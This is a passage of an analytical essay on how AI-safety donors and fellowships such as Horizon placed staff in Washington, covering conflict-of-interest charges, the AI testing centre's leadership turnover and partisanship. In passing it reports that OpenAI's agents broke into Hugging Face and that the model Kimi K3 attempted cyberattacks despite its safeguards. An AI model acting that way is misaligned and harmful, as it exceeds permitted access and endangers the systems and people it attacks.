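*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings in Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for help with AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who sat on a committee that had just unveiled plans to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two of the committees that would write AI rules.

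Bordelon documented where the fellows worked and who funded them. He inferred that they belonged to a network that was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks, and that this could crowd out other concerns and benefit the leading AI companies. Lazzaro called the influence covert. That is too strong for the funding, since Open Philanthropy lists the $2.9 million grant for the first class of fellows on its website, though few voters would have thought to look there. Lazzaro also does not identify any clause that a fellow changed.

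Critics expected the companies to benefit from licensing. The New American, a right-wing magazine that summarised Bordelon's article, quotes the AI researcher Deborah Raji, who thought that only some companies could cope with a licensing system and that it would entrench existing monopolies. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, giving smaller rivals an advantage.

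Levine and Raji can both be right. A hypothetical licence fee of $10 million a year would be 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, and all the revenue of a company that takes in $10 million. If only the most powerful models need a licence, the small company pays nothing, as Levine argued, but it has to pay as soon as it tries to compete with the leaders, which was Raji's concern. A licensing law could therefore protect the leading companies even if everybody who worked on it cared only about safety, so its effect on competition is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

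In December 2023 the same reporter wrote that Google and Microsoft were among the companies paying for congressional staff who worked on AI.

### Senator Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024 Ted Cruz wrote to four agencies about their use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), the law that lets outside bodies lend staff to the government. In his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he questioned how agencies had kept up with President Biden's order on AI, which gave them more than 100 tasks. The White House said they had met every deadline in the first 180 days, but they had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suggested that borrowed staff might have done the rest. He also listed more innocent explanations, such as agencies pausing other projects or giving existing employees extra duties.

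Cruz relied on news reports for evidence that donors were funding the borrowed staff. He cited Politico on Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and a *New York Post* article that said Dustin Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. Cruz concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside". He announced the letters in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. But Schmidt and Moskovitz were wealthy individuals with AI investments, not AI companies. Meta, which Moskovitz co-founded as Facebook, was by then helping to lead a lobbying campaign against the groups that wanted strict rules for advanced models.

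Cruz's complaint about secrecy had better support. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had praised the IPA's flexibility in 2022 but had also found that the government's personnel office lacked complete and accurate data and did not know how often agencies used the scheme. Cruz asked each agency for a list of its borrowed staff, their offices and duties, and copies of their agreements, which would have settled much of the argument if the agencies had answered honestly.

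Cruz set a deadline of 15 July. Agencies had failed to answer his staff's earlier questions, and neither they nor Cruz seem to have published any replies to the new ones. Axios expected a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate that November. They won, and Cruz became the committee's chairman, but by then the administration he had been asking about was leaving office.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, Cruz also asked the Justice Department in November 2024 to investigate whether the think tank GovAI had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign "principal" to register and disclose that work.

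Cruz documented that GovAI had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum, lobbied policymakers and joined the American testing institute's consortium. It was about to hold a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Most of this was already public. The legal argument had some basis, because a foreign principal can be an organisation as well as a government. GovAI's leaders worked in Britain, so its American staff could conceivably have counted as agents of their head office. But Cruz mentioned only "research collaborations" with the British institute, and gave no evidence that the British government directed GovAI's work in Washington.

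Nobody has reported that the Justice Department acted on the request. GovAI was still running a fellowship in Washington in the summer of 2026.

### The Washington Examiner's two investigations

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner looked at what Horizon's fellows had worked on. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studying them at the bureau that writes the rules. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill that would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China while the fellow was there.

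The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and Banks's office did not answer. The fellow may have brought Banks the idea, or Banks may already have wanted tougher chip rules and taken on a fellow who could help. The newspaper's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* extended the complaint to fellowships for journalists.

The Washington Examiner's second investigation, in April 2026, had better evidence. The newspaper used freedom of information law to obtain documents on how Jason Matheny had brought Ben Buchanan into the Biden White House from CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

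The newspaper presented this as a possible conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had funded CSET and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. But the documents weaken the usual version of the charge, since the public, not Open Philanthropy, paid Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House. The newspaper also conceded that his ties to CSET did not mean donors were dictating his opinions.

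Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and that his only superiors had been President Biden and senior White House officials. He also pointed out that President Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts.

### The money, link by link

The financial case against the network rests on a series of payments and job moves:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy grants $55 million to start CSET |
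| 2021 | Moskovitz invests in Anthropic's first funding round, which raises $124 million in all |
| 2021 | Matheny moves from CSET to the White House; further grants bring CSET's total to about $102 million |
| January 2022 | Open Philanthropy pays for the fellowship that becomes Horizon |
| October 2022 | The government restricts chip exports to China |
| 2023 | Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gives Horizon $11.8 million |
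| Early 2025 | Anthropic urges the Trump administration to keep the chip controls; Moskovitz and Tuna move their Anthropic stake to a non-profit |
| November 2026 | Anthropic sells shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion |

Moskovitz also attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

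The links are real, but several of the dates fit poorly with a motive of personal gain. Open Philanthropy started CSET two years before Anthropic existed. Buchanan and his colleagues argued for chip controls before they joined the government, and Anthropic had not released a product when the controls came out. CSET alone received $102 million, almost as much as the $124 million that all of Anthropic's first investors put in together. Someone who wanted to get richer would be unlikely to give away that much in the hope of raising the value of part of that investment.

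Still, the stake grew to roughly $500 million by 2025, according to the Washington Examiner. A policy that raised Anthropic's value by a tenth would then have been worth $50 million to the stake's owners. Conflict-of-interest rules usually depend on whether an official or donor has such an interest, because nobody can check a person's motives. By that test, Moskovitz had a conflict until he gave up the stake, even if it never influenced a grant.

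The transfer removed his personal profit, but not necessarily every interest. Levine, now speaking for the couple, declined to tell the *Times* which non-profit received the shares. If that non-profit supports AI safety groups, their budgets may rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has a closer tie to Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company had hired him to work on safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. If they hold equal amounts, each would still keep about $4 billion. None of the investigations found evidence that Karnofsky used a grant or a fellow to help the company, but his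 family's financial interest in it is much larger than any fellow's could be.

By late 2026, Anthropic and the safety movement had also become harder to treat as one interest group. Moskovitz told the *Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic should slow down. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 people protesting outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". These disputes make it less plausible that the movement acts for Anthropic now, but they are weaker evidence about 2021 or 2022, when Anthropic's safety-minded critics mostly considered it an ally.

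### Orders and like minds

No investigation has produced an email, contract or witness showing that a funder told a placed person what to do. Horizon repeated to the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that hosts direct the fellows' work. Levine denied that Open Philanthropy had any say in screening, training or placing the fellows.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run even the first fellowship independently of Open Philanthropy. One fellow from that year helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks, an unlikely job for someone placed to serve the AI industry.

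The people making these denials have reputations to protect, and fellows who will soon need another job may try to please a funder without being told to. But the investigators found no one who had changed their advice for that reason.

The evidence that funders choose like-minded people is much stronger, and some of it comes from the funder. In its call for the first fellowship, Open Philanthropy wrote that managing the long-term effects of technologies such as AI was one of its top priorities, and that it wanted applicants with interest or expertise in them. Horizon's current call is broader, and it says it does not screen for ideology. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

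Even so, a programme can skew its intake without asking applicants for their opinions. A foundation that offers fellowships to people interested in soil erosion will get few applicants who think it is trivial.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in 2024 that without its grants fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help, and "policymakers would have been slower to act". The Chronicle of Philanthropy, which quotes him, puts the foundation's spending on AI safety at more than $580 million. Open Philanthropy cannot take credit for speeding up policy and also say that its money had no political effect, though it can consistently say that it found capable people and did not interfere in their work.

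### Critics who disagree with each other

The Project On Government Oversight objects to the arrangement regardless of who benefits. Tim Stretton, who directs its work on Congress, thought it improper for Horizon's fellows to handle policies in which their funder has an interest. He described the AI industry inserting staff into Congress to write its own rules, and called that "a conflict of interest." His description fits a fellow funded by an AI company better than one from Horizon, whose largest known donor had invested in an AI company but did not run one. But the principle applies to investors too, because few people would let a drug company's largest shareholder pay for the aide who drafts drug laws, even a shareholder with a sincere interest in medicine.

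Some researchers worry less about who profits than about which harms Congress ignores. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers said that the funded staff were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked in the Biden White House, asked what basis there was for predictions of catastrophe and how likely they were to come true. On this view, spending time on such predictions leaves less time for harms that people suffer now, such as biased hiring software.

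Suppose a Senate office spends ten hours a week on AI, half on present harms and half on extreme risks. A fellow then arrives and spends 40 hours a week on extreme risks. The share of time for present harms drops from 50% to 10%, but the office still spends five hours on them. The fellow crowds out work on present harms only if the regular aide moves to other subjects or the fellow's proposals take up the senator's limited attention. Nobody has measured how often either happens. Zwetsloot said some fellows work on present harms, for example by auditing AI tools for fairness.

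Cruz accused the effective altruist network of burdening the AI industry with rules. Campaigners who want AI development to stop have nearly the opposite complaint. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, has argued that many effective altruist institutions will not fund public advocacy for one because they might lose influence with AI companies. Williams made a similar argument in 2026, that the movement is too close to the industry to stop it. Cruz and the campaigners could agree that the network likes policies the leading companies can accept.

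It is hard to test whether access keeps people from criticising, because criticism that is never voiced leaves no record. Coxon and Adler both criticised AI companies after leaving one, which fits the idea that people keep quiet while they have access, but also fits the possibility that the two left because they had changed their minds. Access to officials creates a similar temptation, since a think tank that hopes to place its next fellow with a senator has a reason to soften its criticism of the senator's bill.

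### Eric Schmidt and the revolving door

Politico reported in 2022 that Schmidt was helping to pay for staff in the White House science office, and later that he had helped to fund dozens of jobs in the administration. Anthropic named both Schmidt and Moskovitz as investors when it announced its first funding round in 2021. Anyone who thinks that Moskovitz's investment tainted the people his foundation supported should think the same of the people Schmidt helped to fund. Schmidt had also spent ten years running one of the world's largest AI developers.

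Schmidt treats AI largely as a contest between nations, while safety-minded donors mostly worry about losing control of it. Their similar methods, despite this difference, suggest that any rich person with a strong opinion about technology could do the same. The press reports do not seem to have harmed Schmidt much. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described a Washington exhibition on AI that promoted his view of the technology and brought officials and companies together.

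Companies can also spend far more on ordinary lobbying. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, about 24 times the cost of Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows. Only part of that lobbying concerned AI. However, lobbyists have to register and report what they are paid, while no equivalent public record exists for most fellows.

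Officials who leave for AI companies raise the question of personal gain more directly than donors do. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute when it signed its testing agreement with Anthropic, went to work for Anthropic in 2025. So did Tarun Chhabra, who had led the White House technology team behind the chip controls. Neither had come to government through an AI fellowship. They had expertise that any AI company would want, and their moves do not show that either had favoured Anthropic while in office. But an official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and Pollard expects many of Anthropic's employees to become millionaires from their shares. Having the government pay every official's salary would not change that. Federal law restricts how former officials may lobby their old colleagues but lets them take the job.

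### What would help

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A public register could list each borrowed official and congressional fellow, which organisation pays for them, how much it pays, who supervises them and what subjects they work on. Cruz asked the agencies for much of this information. With a register, nobody would have needed a freedom of information request to learn that the government had reimbursed Georgetown, and Buchanan could have answered his critics better from the start.

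A register that listed only the paying organisation would miss the original donors behind some grants. Millions of dollars have reached Horizon through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another charity that passes on other people's money. The rule would have to cover original donors who give above some amount, and their large holdings in AI companies. Some donors would stop giving, but that would be a small loss unless they were private people with no stake in AI.

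A fellowship with several funders depends less on any one of them. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon had to raise money widely, and the Chronicle named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among its other supporters. Good Ventures still supplied about 39% of the grants to Horizon listed in tax filings for 2022 to 2024.

The next wave of donors may make the conflict of interest worse. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of two organisations likely to channel much of the new AI wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated, at a much lower valuation than the listing price, that the founders' pledges came to nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away.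 Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so they will start planning their gifts while much of their wealth is still in Anthropic stock. Adding more of these donors would not make a fellowship's funding more independent, because they all share the same financial interest. A fellowship could address this by capping the share of its budget that comes from people with large AI holdings.

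Recusal means staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests or a sponsor's. It works well for narrow matters. A fellow who used to work at OpenAI can leave the room when an agency discusses a contract with OpenAI or the results of a test on its latest model. It works badly for laws, because a bill on testing advanced models may affect only a handful of companies and also be the reason the office wanted a fellow. Stretton's principle, applied strictly, would prevent most AI fellows from working on AI. A workable rule might exclude fellows only from decisions that name a former employer or a company in which a major donor has a large stake. Fellows could follow it only if they knew what their donors owned.

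Host offices normally control their fellows' work, and this is the best protection against funders directing it. But the offices choose from people a programme has already selected, so their control does little to stop programmes from selecting like-minded people. Congress could go further by pooling private donations and letting an independent body choose the fellows, with places for specialists in present harms as well as extreme risks. Donors who care about one problem would probably give less to such a pool.

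The public could pay instead. At Horizon's 2027 rates, salaries and stipends for 20 ordinary fellows would cost $3 million a year. Congress could easily afford that, but if each office had to take $150,000 from its own budget, some would spend the money on something other than AI.

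## Is it partisan? Surveys, elections and dismissals

A fellowship would be partisan if it took people from only one side, even if taxpayers paid every fellow. Critics accuse the whole effective altruism movement of this, and Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left. But by late 2025 Horizon had put nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner.

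### Members, fellows and donors

The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. Only 4.5% leaned right, while 11.9% chose the centre and 7.3% called themselves libertarian. The movement leaned further left two years earlier, when *EA Survey 2022* put 76.6% on the left and 2.9% on the right. Americans in general are much more evenly divided. In late 2024, YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* poll found 26% of US citizens left of centre and 34% right of centre.

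The comparison is loose, because effective altruists live in many countries and nobody knows how well the people who answer represent the rest. Among the respondents the organisers could trace from 2022 to 2024, more than a quarter of those who had called themselves "left" had moved to "center left", though a Republican chief of staff would probably see little difference between the two.

Horizon's fellows are a different group. They don't have to be effective altruists, and most effective altruists don't plan to work in government. In 2024, 12.8% of the most engaged respondents and 7.2% of the others gave government and policy as their main career strategy.

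The survey would be a poor predictor of Horizon's placements. Suppose Horizon had drawn its 15 congressional fellows at random from the respondents, with everyone on the left going to a Democrat and everyone in the centre, on the right or in the libertarian group going to a Republican. By a rough calculation, about four of the 15 would then have worked for Republicans, and the chance of nine or more would have been under 1%. So Horizon must recruit from a politically broader group, or some of its left-leaning fellows must work for Republicans, or both.

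The newspaper counted offices, not fellows' opinions, so its figures cannot settle which is true. They don't show a Republican tilt either, since 15 coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 30% of the time. Republicans had also controlled the House since 2023, and the majority party has more jobs to fill. The conservative Heritage Foundation has recruited Horizon fellows too.

The charge of partisanship fits the donors better. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, says that effective altruist groups have spent $6 billion supporting Democrats and left-wing causes. That total is hard to believe, because the group's report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, counts $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, much of which went to causes such as preventing malaria. The group also counts $135 million in political donations by Dustin Moskovitz's side, all of it to Democrats.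 Whatever the exact sum, Moskovitz has been a major Democratic donor since 2016. A Republican senator offered a fellow at no charge has reason to ask about those donations, even if the fellow votes Republican.

### Four days at the testing centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic, to direct CAISI, its AI testing centre. He lost the post within days. Burns had earlier worked at OpenAI, where he studied how a weaker supervisor might control a stronger AI model, a central problem in AI safety.

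Reporters disagree about what happened. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, published the article and corrected an earlier version that said Burns would leave CAISI.

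Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives his ties to the company as the only reason. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary that "many believe" this was the motive.

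These versions conflict less than they seem to. A new director can be four days into a job and still be filling in forms, and a department can announce a decision that the White House made for it. The main disagreement is about motive, and no official has publicly given one. The department knew where Burns had worked when it chose him, so if his employer was the problem, the objection probably came from someone who had not made that choice.

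The testing continued after Burns's removal. Fall was an experienced science manager who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Less than two weeks after Mitchell's report, the centre had new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials may have negotiated much of this before Fall arrived, but they finished it without Burns.

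Publishing the results became harder. Transformer reports that in May the department removed a description of the new agreements from its website without explanation. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and it let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

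The centre still published some findings about Chinese models. In July it and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of one, Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna's complaint was specifically that the centre had stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and he wanted to know why.

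Fall resigned that month, after three months in the post. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* that the appointment had always been temporary, but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out as well. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that the department gave no details of the circumstances. The centre was losing its leaders as its role grew. Johnson noted that the White House had by then made it one of its main ways of judging which new models were a step change in capability.

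The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November it still hadn't, and the head of NIST was filling in. By then staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters reported that a White House official had blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the plan to move the centre's leaders. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's.

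For a safety-minded specialist who kept a job at the centre throughout 2026, losing the ability to publish tests may have mattered more than the changes of director. Publication lets a test influence legislators, companies and foreign governments that might not otherwise be allowed to read it, even if the specialist's own superiors ignore it.

### The campaign of September 2026

In September 2026, several AI industry leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, warned about catastrophic risks and called for slower development. President Trump rejected the idea. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on 14 September.

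Other officials criticized effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists "as the enemy".

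The public did not seem to share the president's view. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That worry extends well beyond the left, since only 26% of citizens in YouGov's poll were left of centre. Forlini also suggests that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began, though a single poll cannot show that. In another poll, which 80,000 Hours cites, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

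#### Why the administration was hostile

Placement is one possible cause, but it was probably not officials' main objection. In the remarks that Scribner and Forlini quote, officials attacked an ideology and the idea of slowing down, not the fellowships or the offices that host them. The Bull Moose Project complained about a "pipeline" of Democratic operatives and former Obama and Biden officials, but it was describing Anthropic's staff.

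Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon explains more. In February 2026 the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk". He accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military. The department was therefore using effective altruism as an insult months before its September post. Personal dislike also played a part in the quarrel, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

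But the government never treated Anthropic simply as an enemy. Mitchell notes that the NSA was reportedly using the company's Mythos Preview model after Hegseth's declaration. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen contact with the company. The quarrel also doesn't explain why Trump dismissed the same warnings from Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival.

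Disagreement over policy fits the timing best, since the September attacks came right after the calls to slow down. The administration argued that slowing down would let China catch up. According to Forlini, it also feared that a slowdown could sink a stock market that AI shares had pushed up. Officials who believed this would have opposed the AI leaders even if nobody had funded a fellowship.

Some companies and investors would also lose money if development slowed. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the administration as susceptible to outside interests. Trump made his "hoax" remark to a man who sells AI chips, and Sacks is a technology investor. But the industry was divided. OpenAI had asked policymakers to increase the testing centre's funding and support, and in July Sacks had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to eliminate open-source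 competitors. Nobody has shown that a company asked for the September campaign, and two of the largest companies were among its targets.

A dispute over policy most likely set off the campaign, and the quarrel with Anthropic gave officials a name to attack. Placement probably did little to cause it. The campaign may still make it harder for safety-minded applicants to get hired, because an official who has read that effective altruists are un-American will hesitate to hire one.

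The earlier worked model treats backlash as damage that placement causes. Hostility that would have come anyway belongs elsewhere in the model, as a reduction in each fellow's chance of holding a relevant post. If that chance halves, the risk of backlash that the strategy can withstand also halves, just as it would if socialisation halved each fellow's effect.

### Running for office

A president cannot dismiss a member of Congress because of where they used to work. Elected office is also the only form of placement in which voters choose the person, which answers much of the democratic objection, though not the part about rich donors.

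Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and CSET, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new House district in Oregon. He had no experience in politics and made preventing pandemics a main theme of his campaign. A political committee funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and then one of effective altruism's best-known donors, spent more than $10 million to help him. A committee allied with House Democratic leaders added about $1 million, which angered the other candidates.

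Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37% of the vote. Flynn came second with about 18%, or about 13,000 votes, so Bankman-Fried's committee spent roughly $800 per vote. $10 million would have paid for more than 50 fellows at the per-person cost of Open Philanthropy's first class. The spending may have hurt Flynn, because his opponents could present him as a billionaire's candidate. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

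One newcomer's defeat is weak evidence of how an experienced candidate would do. It is also unclear how much a win would have achieved, because Flynn and Salinas were running in the same party's primary and would have voted the same way on most bills. Flynn would have differed mainly in what he chose to work on, which could still matter for a subject that few members of Congress had taken up.

Alex Bores was a more conventional candidate. He had a background in computer science and was already in the New York State Assembly when he sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He then ran as a Democrat for a US House seat in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million in commitments from AI investors and executives, named him its first target. Safety advocates had not placed Bores in the Assembly, so his career is better evidence that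 a sitting politician can take up AI safety than that donors can put safety-minded people in office.

Campaigns also attract opposition spending, which fellowships seldom do, because a company can't run television advertisements against a fellow whose views it dislikes. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, set up Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. They planned to back both Republicans and Democrats, which makes the effort harder to dismiss as a Democratic project. However, candidates who accept this help can expect questions about why an AI company is paying for it.

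### Republicans who want AI staff

Some Republicans in Congress have kept seeking AI expertise despite the administration's attacks. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, whom Trump had endorsed, advertised for a full-time AI staffer a month after the September campaign. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, calls him arguably the most proactive House Republican on AI safety and transparency. In June 2026, about a month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Moran introduced a bill that would make frontier AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He also co-sponsored a bill that would require leading companies to keep the ability to shut down or throttle their models.

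Lobbyists told Irwin that Moran was quietly nudging his party towards a stronger position. Moran rejects that description and says lawmakers decide their policies for themselves. His new fellow will add to the office's capacity without having to change anyone's views there, the kind of help Hall and Deardorff think works best. But Moran is doing the recruiting, and he asked for expertise in AI, policy research or national security, so he may well choose somebody with no connection to the AI safety movement.

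The fellow will also start in a weaker position than Moran might have hoped. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the majority party hires most committee staff, who have most of the technical knowledge. From January, Moran's party will have fewer experts of its own to consult, which may make the fellow more useful to him. But the fellow may have less chance of getting a bill passed, because Moran will be in the minority and does not sit on the committees that handle major AI legislation.

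Senator Jim Banks, another Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and worked on tighter chip controls. The Washington Examiner points out that national security hawks and effective altruists tend to agree about export controls. Concern about China also led politicians from both parties to defend the testing centre. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let the centre publish its research where possible, and praised its work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Khanna, a Democrat, made a similar argument seven weeks later.

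An alliance based on competition with China has limits. A senator may want a specialist who knows how to keep chips out of Chinese data centres but not want to regulate American companies. If the specialist argues for a rule that slows those companies down, the senator may see it as helping China. Moran's bills are more encouraging for safety advocates because they would impose duties on American developers.

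Horizon also runs a network outside Congress with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and the Center for a New American Security, a bipartisan one that works on defence and foreign policy. Such organisations matter partly because, as 80,000 Hours notes, many people who spend their careers in government work at research organisations when their party is out of power. A specialist with friends only at Democratic think tanks will not hear about many jobs in a Republican administration.

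### Power that changes hands

80,000 Hours considers political appointments more influential than civil service jobs, but appointees leave with the president. If each party holds the White House half the time, an appointee needs at least twice a career official's influence while in office to achieve as much over the long run. That is plausible for a senior appointee but less so for a junior one, who may spend the whole term learning the job.

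Some appointees leave before the president does. Sacks left his White House role in early 2026, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios. Influence over AI policy then passed to several people who had not worked much on it, including Wiles. Straight Arrow News counted Fall as the third head of the testing centre to leave in about a year. A programme that had spent two years getting to know the right officials would have had to start again.

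Suppose a programme has 20 people, and each has a 10% chance of holding a relevant post when a policy window opens, but only if their own party is in power. If the two parties are equally likely to be in power, the chance that at least one person is in post at the right time is 44% when all 20 belong to one party and 65% when ten belong to each. Dividing the group makes it less likely that nobody is in post, while the expected number in post stays at one.

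A group divided between the parties can be worse if its members need to work as a team, as Chwieroth's economists seem to have done. In the example, the one-party programme averages two people in post when its party governs, while the divided programme never averages more than one. A funder who thinks one official can do little alone might reasonably support only one party's people and accept having nobody in office half the time.

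Career posts only partly avoid this problem. In 2026, the testing centre's career staff could stay when their directors left, but they lost much of their freedom to publish. The procurement officers Spenkuch and colleagues studied also did worse work under presidents they disagreed with. A career official may have to wait years for a sympathetic government, and will be useful then only if the agency still has the staff and authority to act.

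People usually have to choose a party early, so a balanced programme needs some who have already chosen each one. It won't find many Republicans among effective altruists. Fewer than 100 of the 2,078 people in the 2024 survey leaned right, and some of them don't live in the United States. If the programme wants ten fellows whom a Republican White House would appoint, it will have to recruit most of them elsewhere, for instance from defence, conservative law or the technology industry. Many of these recruits will care more about China than about losing control of AI, and the programme will have to decide how much of that difference it can accept.
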